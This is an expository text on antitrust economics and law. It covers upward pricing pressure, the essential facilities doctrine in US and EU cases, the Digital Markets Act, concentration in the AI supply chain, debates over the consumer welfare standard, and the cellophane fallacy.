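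The fourth assumption is more troublesome, because two demand curves can fit the existing data equally well and part company at higher prices. Suppose that demand for the shoes is a straight line, so that each $1 on both prices costs each brand 750 pairs however high the price goes. In thousands of pairs, each brand then sells 115 − 0.75P, and the merged firm's best price satisfies

P − 60 = (115 − 0.75P) / 0.75

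This gives a price of $106.67. Now suppose instead that the elasticities stay constant. At the original price each brand has an elasticity of 2.5, or 1.875 if both prices rise together. The merged firm's Lerner index is 1/1.875, or 0.533, and its price is 60/(1 − 0.533), or $128.57. Sales, margins and diversion before the merger are the same in both cases.

| Cost saving | UPP | New price, straight-line demand | New price, constant elasticity |
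|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $106.67 | $128.57 |
| 5 percent | $7 | $105.17 | $122.14 |

The two curves give very different price rises, but UPP is the same for both. This is a good reason to use it as a first test, though a UPP of zero does not guarantee that a merger is harmless. With a cost saving of one sixth, straight-line demand still gives a price of $101.67. The saving also makes the second brand more profitable, so the merged firm gains more from each customer who switches to it. The simple formula leaves this out.

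In *Upward Price Pressure, Merger Simulation, and Merger Simulation Light*, Noel (2011) preferred a lighter form of merger simulation, built on upward price pressure (UPP), to either UPP alone or full merger simulation. He also warned that UPP still needed proper testing.

Market shares are still used to challenge mergers in court. Shapiro (2024) writes in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines* that the American agencies define a market and invoke the structural presumption every time they challenge a merger between existing competitors, because that is how they win. He welcomes a passage in the 2023 guidelines saying that the agencies use economic models to indicate the scale of competition, "not to precisely predict outcomes". He hopes it will discourage judges from ruling against the government merely because its expert has not put a figure on the harm. For the shoe merger, an expert could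 say with some confidence that prices would rise, but whether the predicted increase was 5 or 22 percent would depend mostly on the demand curve the expert assumed.

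## The case for looking at control of essential inputs

Merger simulation and upward pricing pressure both start from the products that buyers choose between. A firm may also have power because every maker of those products needs something that only it can supply, even if its sales are a tiny part of the industry's revenue.

Suppose many competing companies make smoke alarms. Each alarm contains one sensor, which a single firm makes for $2 and sells for $2. Everything else costs $98, so an alarm sells for $100. The elasticity of demand for sensors is then

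ε·(w/P)

where ε is the elasticity of demand for alarms, w is the price of a sensor and P is the price of an alarm. If ε is 2, the result is only 0.04. Doubling the sensor's price would make alarms 2 percent dearer and cut sales by about 4 percent, so the sensor maker would gain by charging more. Its best price satisfies the Lerner condition

(w − 2)/w = (w + 98)/(2w)

If the elasticity of demand for alarms, ε, stays at 2, the firm would charge $102 for its input. Alarms would then cost $200, and people would buy a quarter as many. A firm that began with 2 percent of the industry's revenue could therefore double the price of alarms.

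In practice, alarm makers would redesign the product or pay someone to develop another sensor long before the price reached $102. The sensor maker has power only while they can do neither. It also has a 100 percent share of sensors, which would easily pass the hypothetical monopolist test as a market, so looking for essential inputs is partly a way of choosing which market to examine. But even a sole supplier has little power if ten other firms could start making sensors next month. Courts therefore ask whether a rival demanding access to such an input could manage without it.

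### The American doctrine and its retreat

American lawyers trace the essential facilities doctrine to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). Twenty-four railways met at St Louis, and a group of them had bought the bridges, ferry and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi and enter the city. The Supreme Court thought no railway could practically serve St Louis without these facilities. It let the group keep them on condition that any other railway could become an owner on reasonable terms, or use them on nearly the same terms as the owners.

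In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), the essential input was transmission lines. Otter Tail supplied electricity to 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. When a few towns decided to set up their own utilities, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Otter Tail had illegally used its control of transmission to protect its retail business.

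A federal appeals court in Chicago turned such cases into a four-part test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI, a new long-distance telephone company, could reach its customers only through AT&T's local networks. It had to prove four things:

1. A monopolist controlled the essential facility.
2. A competitor could not practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denied the competitor the use of it.
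4. The monopolist could feasibly have provided access.

MCI succeeded. Under the first part of the test, a firm can be liable even if its share of the final market is small, but not if its share of the input is small. Neither Otter Tail nor AT&T had a small share of either.

The Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A New York law firm complained that Verizon, which owned the local telephone network, had neglected rivals' orders to keep customers from switching to them. A 1996 statute already required Verizon to share its network, and regulators had penalised it for its failures. The Court refused to add an antitrust duty. It said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it now. It added that the doctrine served no purpose where a regulator could order access.

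The Court left room for cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which it placed "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. In that case, the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the fourth, although the ticket was probably profitable, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the retail price. Verizon, by contrast, had never shared its network voluntarily. Since *Trinko*, American plaintiffs have usually needed evidence that the defendant ended a similar profitable arrangement, so control of an input is rarely enough.

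### What forced sharing costs

One of the Court's reasons in *Trinko* was that forced sharing discourages investment. A company that can spend $100 million on a network with a one in four chance of success will build it only if success would be worth at least $400 million. If courts let rivals use successful networks for fees that repay only the $100 million, the company can expect to recover $25 million on average, so it will not build. A court could instead set fees that repay $400 million, but it would have to estimate how risky the project had looked before anyone knew it would work.

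The Court also feared that rivals would rent a network when they could have built their own. This matters less if judges apply the second part of the *MCI* test strictly, because a rival that cannot duplicate the network would not have built one anyway. Sharing could still weaken the owner's incentive to invest, but how much that matters depends on how the input came to exist. Much of Verizon's network dated from the decades when its predecessors were regulated monopolies that ran little risk of losing money.

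The other main objection is that judges could hardly avoid setting prices. Ordering the sensor maker to supply everyone would not make alarms cheaper, because the company would earn as much by selling sensors at $102 to competing alarm makers as by making every alarm itself. Requiring equal treatment would not help either, because an owner that also sells the final product can charge its own subsidiary the same high price and lose nothing. Defenders of the doctrine reply that courts can sometimes use a price set by a regulator, as they could in *Otter Tail*, or the price the owner already charges other customers. These solutions work better for electricity than for a new technology that nobody has sold yet.

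Economists associated with the University of Chicago reasoned that an owner has little reason to refuse to sell an input if it can collect its whole monopoly profit through the input's price, and they inferred that most refusals have innocent explanations. Their inference fails if a regulator limits that price, since the owner can then collect the rest of the profit only in the final market. Otter Tail was in roughly this position. An owner may also refuse because it expects a successful customer to develop a substitute for the input later.

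### Indispensability in European law

European courts have been more willing to order access. In *Magill* (1995), three broadcasters each published a guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop an Irish company from publishing a weekly guide covering all three broadcasters. The Court of Justice held that this was an abuse. Nobody else could supply the listings, and viewers wanted a combined guide that the broadcasters did not offer. The argument about investment was weak here, because a broadcaster has to draw up a schedule whether or not it can sell the listings.

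*Bronner* (1998) made the rule stricter. Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with 3.6 percent of national daily circulation. His rival Mediaprint had about 47 percent and ran the only nationwide early-morning home delivery service, which Bronner wanted to use for a fee. The Court said Mediaprint could refuse unless the service was indispensable. Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks, even if they were less convenient. It was also not enough that a small newspaper could not afford its own delivery network. He would have had to show that a second network was uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's.

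In its September 2026 guidelines, the European Commission applies this strict test when a dominant firm refuses to share an input that it owns and developed solely for its own use. Buying an input through a competitive procedure counts as developing it. The input must be indispensable, meaning the firm asking for access cannot realistically duplicate it, cannot obtain an equivalent elsewhere and cannot enter the market or remain viable without it. The refusal must also be capable of eliminating all effective competition from that firm. If the input is intellectual property, the refusal must normally also block a new product for which there is potential demand, as in *Magill*.

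Indispensability is no longer required in four situations that the Commission describes:

1. The dominant firm cuts off an existing customer that competes with it, although the customer's orders are ordinary and it follows normal commercial practice.
2. The dominant firm developed the input so that other companies could use it, but denies or restricts access for some of them.
3. A law, regulation or contract already limits the firm's freedom to decide who gets access, and the firm does not comply.
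4. The firm offers access on unfair or unreasonable terms that hinder it, for example by delaying negotiations.

The second comes from the *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Android Auto puts phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Google refused to make it work with an app from the energy company Enel for finding and booking charging points. Enel's app could survive without the dashboard, so Google would probably have won under *Bronner*. But Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps as well as its own, so the Court held that *Bronner* did not apply. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible, and it could ask for a reasonable contribution to the cost.

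Even where the Commission need not prove that an input is indispensable, it must show that the firm is dominant, that it departed from normal competition and that its conduct could exclude rivals. The importance of the input makes exclusion more likely. One drawback of the new rule is that it protects a firm that keeps its platform closed to everyone more than one that opens it to some. The Court would answer that a firm that opens its platform has chosen to profit from other companies' products, so an order to admit one more product interferes less with its plans.

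### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids much of this inquiry. It imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. It applies to listed services, such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing. Article 3 sets three requirements for being a gatekeeper, with a numerical presumption for each. The Commission does not have to define a market, calculate a share or prove harm.

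| Requirement | When the Commission presumes it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway for businesses | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
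| Entrenched and durable position | User thresholds met in each of the last three years |

These thresholds measure the size of the company and the reach of its service, and the Commission infers from them that businesses depend on the service. The inference can be wrong, because a service's 10,000 business users may all use three competing services too. A company can therefore present evidence that, exceptionally, it does not meet the requirements despite meeting the thresholds. In February 2024 the Commission accepted such arguments for Apple's iMessage and for Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the thresholds, as it did with the iPad's operating system.

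The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, found the Act "fit for purpose" and proposed no amendment. By then there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services. The Commission had opened seven non-compliance investigations and had fined Apple and Meta in two of them. It reported that alternative app stores had appeared and that more than 40 companies had adopted new tools for moving users' data. These developments suggest that gatekeepers have changed their behaviour, but they are little evidence of whether the thresholds identify the right companies. The campaign group EDRi, in *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), blamed weak enforcement and political interference for the gatekeepers' continued dominance.

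Kirkwood (2026) notes in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that the review did not add generative AI to the list of covered services. The Commission may still designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category already on the list.

Cloud computing has been a harder case for the thresholds. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were important gateways, although neither met the thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). According to CNA's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, the Commission relied on their capacity and investment, their large user bases, the cost of switching and the appeal of their AI tools. Amazon replied that the Commission had disregarded the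 range of cloud services available, and Microsoft replied that the Commission was ignoring Google's growing power.

On 30 November CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that a final decision was due within weeks. It gave global market shares of 28 percent for Amazon, 21 percent for Microsoft and 14 percent for Google. If their European shares are similar, Amazon and Microsoft would probably not count as dominant under Article 102. But a company that has built its software around one provider may still find it very costly to leave.

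### Chokepoints in the AI supply chain

Cloud computing is one layer of an AI model's supply chain. Models run on specialised chips in data centres, and the chips depend on a few manufacturing processes and refined minerals. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a single-author preprint, estimates an HHI for each layer.

| Layer | HHI | Shares counted |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 | Firms |
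| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Firms |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need | 4,174 | Firms |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 8,100 | Firms |
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the circuits | 10,000 | Firms |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 | Countries |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 | Countries |

Concentration is much higher among the suppliers of chips and minerals than among the companies the public knows. The figures are less precise than they look. The one for packaging, for example, is 90 squared, so it seems to include only the leading firm, though the others could add at most 100 points.

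A bigger difficulty is that the last two rows show concentration by country rather than by firm. If ten equal firms in one country produced 99 percent of the world's gallium, the index by country would be about 9,800, but the index by firm would be about 980. The index by country is more useful for judging the risk that a government will stop exports, and the index by firm is more useful for judging the risk that a producer will raise its price.

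Akimitsu thinks losing the supply of an input is a greater danger than paying more for it, because each input is such a small part of the final cost that a higher price would barely matter. This is true of a moderate increase, but the sensor maker could charge 51 times its cost because sensors were such a small part of the cost of an alarm. A sole supplier that charges much less must have some other reason for restraint, such as fear that its customers will finance a competitor.

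The preprint also treats the market boundaries as settled because it assumes that no user can find a substitute for any of these steps, which a plaintiff relying on *Bronner* would have to prove. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. By 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was still able to make fairly advanced chips with older machines, at greater expense. The older machines are a poor substitute, but European courts do not normally consider an input indispensable just because the alternative is worse. Akimitsu's claim that antitrust law cannot reach these layers is also too strong in ASML's case, because the company is based in the EU and subject to Article 102.

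Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, count relationships between organisations rather than measuring sales. They began with 36 major model developers, searched the web for documents published since November 2022, and used a language model to extract links such as supply, investment, ownership and partnership. They built a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 documents.

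An HHI based on such links can differ greatly from one based on revenue, because a count of links gives a small pilot project the same weight as a contract worth billions of dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip designer has 20 of the 100 documented relationships in its layer, and 80 small firms have one each. The HHI is 20² + 80 × 1² = 480, or 0.048 on a scale of 0 to 1. If the designer also earns 90 percent of the revenue and the small firms share the rest equally, the HHI by revenue is about 8,100, or 0.81.

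Weighting the links by revenue would correct this, but it could still miss a chokepoint. A lithography company may have few customers and a small share of the chain's revenue, yet every advanced chip may depend on it. An analyst could find the chokepoint by tracing every route from raw materials to finished models and checking which suppliers appear on all of them. The map by Cen and colleagues can support this because it records the direction of supply. However, its coverage is densest around the large model developers where the mapping began, and public documents leave out private deals. An analyst could therefore underestimate a supplier if some of its links are missing, or wrongly conclude that it is irreplaceable if the map omits an alternative.

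## Consumer welfare and broader accounts of corporate power

A company that controls an essential input might use it to raise prices, drive out a rival or win favours from a government. A measure that predicts price rises well may be useless for predicting the other two, so anyone judging a proxy for power must first decide which harm matters. Since the late 1970s American courts have mostly focused on harm to consumers. Critics think this ignores much of what large companies can do to workers, suppliers, competitors and politics.

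### Bork's case for a single aim

In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), the legal scholar Robert Bork argued that antitrust law should focus on consumers. The paradox was that courts were using the law to protect firms from competition, when it was meant to promote competition. In 1967, for example, the Supreme Court sided with a local maker of frozen pies in Salt Lake City against three national companies that had cut their prices. The local firm's share had fallen from about 67 to 45 percent, but it still led the market and made money.

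Bork thought that a judge who had to protect both shoppers and small businesses had no principled way to decide a case in which low prices helped shoppers but hurt a local firm. The statutes gave no rule for weighing lower prices against the failure of small businesses. Legislators can make that trade-off because voters can remove them. A judge with a single aim can give reasons that the losing side can check. The single aim also restrains enforcers, since an official who dislikes a company can nearly always find some social harm to blame on it, but needs evidence to show that it will raise prices.

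In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), the Supreme Court quoted Bork's description of the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription". Bork's history is less convincing than his argument about judges. He claimed that the Congress of 1890 cared only about economic efficiency, but few politicians of the time spoke in those terms. The legal scholar Robert Lande reread the debates in 1982 and concluded that legislators mainly objected to monopolists taking consumers' money.

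### Whose welfare counts

Lande's distinction matters because Bork's "consumer welfare" included the gains of sellers. Economists call the combined gains of buyers and sellers total surplus. The buyers' part, consumer surplus, is the most they would have paid minus what they actually pay.

Suppose several firms sell 1,000 garden benches a year at their marginal cost of $100. Two of them merge, the market price rises to $105 and sales fall to 900. The remaining buyers pay $4,500 more in total, but this money goes to the sellers, so it doesn't change total surplus. The only net loss comes from the 100 lost sales. If demand is a straight line, that loss is half of $5 × 100, or $250. A cost saving of 28 cents a bench would outweigh it, even though buyers would be $4,750 worse off.

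Canada had a real case of this kind when Superior Propane bought its main competitor. The Competition Tribunal estimated that the merger would save about C$29 million a year in costs and lose about C$3 million through reduced sales, while customers would pay the company about C$40 million more. It allowed the merger under a statutory defence for efficient mergers, which Parliament repealed in 2023. American agencies have been stricter and normally credit a cost saving only if it is likely to prevent harm to buyers.

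Modern defenders of the consumer welfare standard usually take welfare to mean consumer surplus. Hovenkamp defines the standard in terms of output and thinks antitrust law should aim for the highest output consistent with sustainable competition, counting quality and innovation as well as quantity. This version addresses the complaint that the standard considers only price, but it loses some of the simplicity that Bork valued, because a court can count units more easily than it can compare a cheaper product now with a better one in five years.

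### From Brandeis to Khan

The politicians who passed the antitrust statutes warned of dangers besides high prices. Senator John Sherman said in 1890 that a country that would not "endure a king as a political power" should not endure one over the necessaries of life. In *Brown Shoe* (1962) the Supreme Court held that Congress had accepted occasional higher prices to keep industries decentralised.

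Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, gave this view its best-known form. He thought people who spent their working lives taking orders from a distant owner got little practice governing themselves, and that very large companies were therefore bad for democracy even when they were efficient. In 1913 he defended manufacturers' right to fix retail prices because he feared big stores would sell famous brands at a loss until small shops closed.

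Lina Khan revived the worry about low prices in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017). American courts require a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing to show that a firm sold below cost and was likely to recover its losses later by raising prices. Khan argued that this test did not suit Amazon, whose investors had accepted years of small profits in return for growth. The company could recover its losses on other products, or through the fees it charged sellers. It also ran the marketplace and warehouses that many competing sellers depended on, so it could learn from their sales which products to copy.

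One of Khan's examples was Quidsi, which sold nappies online. After Quidsi turned down a takeover approach from Amazon, Amazon cut its own nappy prices by up to 30 percent, and it bought the company in 2010. Khan wanted either stricter rules on predatory pricing and on platforms that compete with their own users, or regulation of platforms like public utilities.

Tim Wu, another legal scholar, took the title of *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) from Brandeis. He proposed that courts stop trying to calculate consumer welfare and instead ask whether a firm's conduct was part of competition or a way of suppressing it.

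### Measuring power over workers, suppliers, rivals and politics

Of the harms that these writers add, power over workers is the easiest to measure. A firm that can hold wages down because its workers have few other employers has monopsony power, the buyer's equivalent of monopoly power. If it must pay a wage of w(L) to attract L workers, and they bring in revenue of R(L), its profit is R(L) − w(L)·L. At the most profitable number of workers,

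dR/dL = w + L·(dw/dL)

The left side is the revenue that one more worker adds, which economists call the marginal revenue product (MRP). Rearranging gives

(MRP − w)/w = 1/η

where η is the percentage by which the firm's workforce shrinks in the long run if it cuts wages by 1 percent. This is the Lerner condition with the buyer and seller exchanged. If η is 4, a worker who adds $25 an hour earns $20. Economists can estimate η from how many workers leave, or fail to apply, when one employer's pay falls behind, though other features of a job often change along with its pay.

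José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and Marshall Steinbaum used concentration instead in *Labor Market Concentration*, first circulated in 2017. They took vacancies from the website CareerBuilder, treated each occupation in each commuting area as a market, and computed an HHI from employers' shares of the vacancies. The average across more than 8,000 markets was about 3,150. In a simple regression, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of concentration was associated with a 5 percent fall in advertised wages. The fall was 17 percent when they used changes in the number of employers hiring for the same occupation in other areas to isolate the effect of concentration.

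That method fails if demand for an occupation declines nationally, because the decline could reduce both wages and the number of employers hiring. The market boundaries are also doubtful, because a cashier can become a receptionist more easily than a nurse can become a pharmacist. An average over markets gives a small town the same weight as Chicago, so it greatly overstates the concentration that the typical worker faces.

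In 2021, Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt avoided some of these problems by studying hospital mergers. Where a merger greatly increased concentration among local hospitals, the wages of nurses and pharmacy workers were about 7 percent lower four years later than they would otherwise have been. Smaller increases had no detectable effect, and the mergers did not affect the wages of unskilled workers, who could find jobs outside hospitals. Employer concentration therefore seems to be a useful warning sign only for specialised workers.

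Power over suppliers can be measured with the same formula, with farmers or authors in place of workers, and an agency can often get the data from a company's purchase records. Rivals' access is harder to measure. Enforcers can calculate whether a rival with the same costs as the dominant firm could survive at that firm's prices. But under the Commission's September guidelines, this test has limited relevance to conduct unrelated to price, according to Mondaq's *EU Article 102 Guidelines* (2026). There is no comparable calculation for a platform that shows a rival's product on the fourth page of its search results.

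Nobody has a usable general measure of political power. American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying, and in 2021 Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found that this spending rose after mergers and stayed higher. But spending is a poor guide to influence, since a company that can threaten to close a town's only factory may not need lobbyists. The news media are a partial exception, because Prat proposed an index in 2018 that uses each owner's share of voters' attention to put an upper limit on the owner's ability to swing an election, whether or not it has ever tried.

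### A cheap shop with poor suppliers

Whether a company is judged harmful can depend on which kind of harm is counted. For example, an online shop might sell a million jars of honey a year at $10 each, paying beekeepers $7 a jar and spending another $2 a jar on handling. Once most beekeepers depend on the shop, it might cut their payment to $6.

In the first version, every beekeeper can produce honey for $5, so they all keep producing. To grow, the shop lowers its price to $9.50 and sells 1.1 million jars. In the second version, some beekeepers have costs between $6 and $7, so they stop. Only 800,000 jars are left, and the shop can sell them for $11 each.

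| Change per year | Beekeepers carry on | Some give up |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | +$0.53 million | −$0.90 million |
| Beekeepers | −$0.90 million | −$0.90 million |
| Shop | +$0.65 million | +$1.40 million |
| Total | +$0.28 million | −$0.40 million |

The beekeepers lose the same amount in both versions, but in the first the shop passes some of that money on to its customers, while in the second its power over suppliers also hurts customers. A court that counted only customers' welfare, or one that counted total surplus, would welcome the first version and object to the second. Someone who cared about the beekeepers would object to both. Hovenkamp's defence of output as a measure works well in the second version, and the two schools disagree about the first.

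American law is less hostile to the beekeepers than this suggests. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that sugar refiners broke the law if they agreed on what to pay beet farmers. In 2022 a federal judge stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger threatened the advances paid to authors of likely bestsellers, and the government did not have to prove that readers would pay more. The beekeepers would have a good case if the honey shop had gained its power by colluding with other shops or buying its main competitor, but a much weaker one if it had simply grown.

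### The argument over discretion

Khan's main criticism of the consumer welfare standard is that enforcers applying it notice harm too late. Prices may rise only after rivals have gone, and by then a court can do little to bring them back. Defenders of the standard reply that the problem is how much proof courts demand. The standard itself allows a court to consider future prices and innovation, so judges could relax the test for predatory pricing without adopting new aims. This is a good answer in principle, but courts have applied demanding tests for four decades, so Khan's supporters have some reason to doubt that judges will relax them.

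Bork's followers say the broader view gives judges several aims and no way to weigh them against each other. Blocking the honey shop's price cut would help beekeepers but hurt families on tight budgets, and an enforcer could justify either blocking or allowing it. Wu replies that protecting competition is also a single aim, and that judges understand it better than economic forecasts. But every successful firm takes business from its rivals. To distinguish a better product from an unfair tactic, a judge usually has to ask what the conduct does for customers, which brings back much of the consumer welfare standard.

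A modest version of the broader view survives this criticism. Courts can count losses to workers and suppliers from reduced competition, because economists can estimate them in much the same way as losses to buyers. Political power is different, and a legislature worried about it could limit it more directly, for instance through rules on lobbying or media ownership.

### Enforcers in 2026

American enforcers have kept parts of both approaches. The 2023 merger guidelines cover mergers that reduce competition for workers and suppliers. The FTC has also used the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against price discrimination that Congress passed largely to protect small shops from chains. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026), the FTC examined a contract that allegedly barred the T-shirt maker Gildan from giving other wholesalers some of the prices and discounts it gave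 S&S, a major distributor. The agency closed the case in October after the companies changed the contract. On mergers, however, Mondaq's *US M&A Activity* (2026) finds the agencies more willing to settle than their predecessors, while state governments have challenged deals that federal agencies let through.

The EU's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 (European Commission, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese*, 2026) widen the aims of merger control in a way Brandeis would have disliked. They count scale, innovation, investment and resilience, including secure supplies and readiness for defence, among the benefits that some consolidation may bring. They also say that merger control maintains a "balance of power that is essential to democratic societies", but offer no way to measure that balance. The Commission would count lower wages as a harm when they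 result from less competition between employers, but would ignore job losses from an ordinary restructuring.

Merging companies would have to show that the benefits are verifiable, depend on the merger and reach substantially the same consumers whom it harms. The Commission would then weigh the benefits against the harms. Where it can, it would estimate the money value of quality from what consumers would pay for it, and discount more distant effects. Otherwise it would compare rough orders of magnitude.

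Suppose a merger of two mobile networks immediately adds €2 to customers' monthly bills and may improve the service after three years. If customers value the improvement at €4 a month, then over ten years, at a discount rate of 5 percent, the merger helps them only if the chance of improvement is at least 77 percent. If they value it at €6, a 51 percent chance is enough. The Commission would have to rely heavily on the companies to estimate both the probability and the value.

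BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, objects to this in its *Review of the EU Merger Guidelines* (2026). It uses a similar telecoms merger to argue that large companies could set a speculative future benefit against a predictable price rise. It wants price effects to remain the overriding consideration, and penalties for companies that win approval by promising benefits they fail to deliver. It also wants the riskiest mergers to be presumed harmful, since the draft already uses market share bands to presume some mergers harmless. ERT (2026), a group representing large European industrial companies, welcomes the draft's recognition of scale and resilience. CCPC (2026), the Irish competition authority, joined six other national authorities in welcoming the draft's modernisation while warning against any relaxation of merger control.

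The consumer groups' position is close to the narrow standard that Khan attacked, but in Europe it is the stricter position. Broader aims do not by themselves make enforcement tougher, because a government that may consider interests other than those of consumers can also find more reasons to approve a merger.

Some evidence counts against the claim that consolidation helps innovation. Barbini and Renié (2026), in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, describe a study that the Commission published in September, covering almost 4,000 mergers it had approved since 1990. Over the five years after a merger, patents weighted by citations fell by about 18 percent among both the merging firms and their rivals, while average markups and profits rose by 3 to 5 percent. These averages cannot show that any particular merger would reduce innovation, and patents miss much of the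 innovation in services. But the results give the Commission little reason to assume that scale will bring innovation, and they support requiring companies to prove that it will.

The draft may also go further than the law allows. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission issues new draft merger control guidelines launches public consultation* (2026) points out that the legal test in the merger regulation has not changed, and the law firm cannot see how the Commission could lawfully approve a merger that significantly impedes effective competition just because it serves industrial policy. *The proposed refresh of EU merger control* (Meyring, Hoolihan and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials are already applying the new approach to live cases, so companies may not have to wait for a court to settle the point.

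## The cellophane fallacy

Courts and agencies usually define a market by looking at which products buyers treat as substitutes. This is unreliable when a firm is already powerful, because buyers are responding to a price the firm has raised. If that price is high enough, they will turn to products they would not have considered at a lower one, and the firm will seem to have many competitors. American antitrust lawyers know this problem from a case about cellophane.

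### The case against du Pont

In December 1947 the Justice Department sued du Pont for monopolising cellophane, a transparent film that companies used to wrap cigarettes, sweets and fresh food. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the case, *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1956), du Pont made almost 75 percent of the cellophane sold in the United States, and its only American rival, Sylvania, made the rest. But measured by area, du Pont had only 17.9 percent of flexible wrapping materials, which included waxed paper, aluminium foil and a glossy paper called glassine.

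The Court was willing to assume that du Pont had monopoly power if cellophane was a market by itself, but it chose the wider market by four votes to three. It held that products belong in the same market if buyers find them "reasonably interchangeable" for the same purposes. Cellophane competed with other materials in every use, accounting for less than 7 percent of the wrapping on bakery products and 47 percent on fresh produce. The Court also accepted the trial judge's finding that customers were very sensitive to price.

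In his dissent, Chief Justice Earl Warren pointed out that cellophane had cost seven times as much as glassine in 1929 and still cost more than twice as much in 1949, yet businesses had bought more and more of it. Between 1924 and 1932, du Pont cut the price of plain cellophane by 84 percent. Sylvania matched every du Pont price change, while the price of glassine stayed the same. Glassine's steady price suggests that its makers did not see cellophane as a close competitor, but it is not conclusive, because makers already selling at cost could not have cut their prices no matter how many customers they lost.

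### What the switching showed

In *United States v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co* (1953), the trial court in Delaware required the government to show that du Pont could "arbitrarily" raise prices. The judge thought du Pont would have lost both sales and profit by raising them. But any firm that already charges its most profitable price, monopolist or not, would lose both by charging more.

Suppose that buyers will take 100 − P units of a product at a price of P dollars, and that each unit costs $20 to make. A sole seller's profit is

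(P − 20)·(100 − P)

The derivative of profit is 120 − 2P, so the most profitable price is $60. The firm sells 40 units and makes $1,600. If an analyst applies the hypothetical monopolist test at this price, a 5 percent increase to $63 reduces sales to 37 units and profit to $1,591. Because the increase reduces profit, the analyst adds other products to the market, and the monopolist's share falls. The table shows the results for other starting prices.

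| Starting price | Profit before | Profit after a 5 percent rise | Analyst widens the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $79 | No |
| $40 | $1,200 | $1,276 | No |
| $57 | $1,591 | $1,600 | No |
| $60 | $1,600 | $1,591 | Yes |

The elasticity of demand in this example is P/(100 − P), which is 0.25 at the competitive price of $20 and 1.5 at the monopoly price. Werden (1998), in *Demand Elasticities in Antitrust Analysis*, explains that demand normally becomes more elastic as the price rises, and that a monopolist always sets a price at which the elasticity is above 1. If it were below 1, the firm could raise its price and take in more money while making fewer units. A monopolist therefore keeps raising its price until its customers become sensitive to price.

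One would thus expect customers to be sensitive to price whether du Pont had a monopoly or many close rivals, so their sensitivity could not show which was true. Treating substitution at the current price as proof that a firm lacks market power is now called the cellophane fallacy. This error does not prove that du Pont should have lost the case.

The economists George Stocking and Willard Mueller identified the problem in a 1955 article on the trial judgment, before the Supreme Court heard the appeal. The majority quoted their comparison of the wrapping materials but left out their conclusion that du Pont had monopoly power, and Warren noted the omission. Donald Turner, an antitrust scholar, criticised the Court's reasoning in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1956.

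Stocking and Mueller also compared du Pont's profits on cellophane with its profits on rayon. *The Dead Hand of Cellophane and the Federal Google and Facebook Antitrust* (White 2022) recounts that du Pont made both from the same basic raw materials. Its share of the rayon industry was about 20 percent, much the same as its share of flexible wrapping, but in rayon it faced as many as 18 rivals. From 1929 until after the 1938 recession, its average return before tax was 29.6 percent on cellophane and 6.3 percent on rayon. If flexible wrapping was the right market, du Pont had similar shares of the two industries but very different profits. Some of the difference in profits may have been a reward for inventing moisture-proof cellophane, but it was still more informative than the fact that some customers switched.

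### Why mergers are different

The current price is usually a sensible starting point for the test in a merger case, because the agency wants to know whether the merger will raise it. Suppose two firms make the product in the example and compete as in Cournot's model. The price is $46.67, and a merger would raise it to $60, an increase of 29 percent. The test correctly treats their product as a market, even though the starting price is well above cost.

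If the two firms were already colluding at $60, the test would fail to identify the market. A merger would not raise the price immediately, but it would remove the chance of the collusion breaking down. If du Pont had bought Sylvania, for instance, customers might have seen no change in price but lost their best chance of a price war. The economist Philip Nelson notes in *Monopoly Power, Market Definition, and the Cellophane Fallacy* that the merger guidelines then in force called for the agencies to use a more competitive price if existing conditions strongly suggested coordination.

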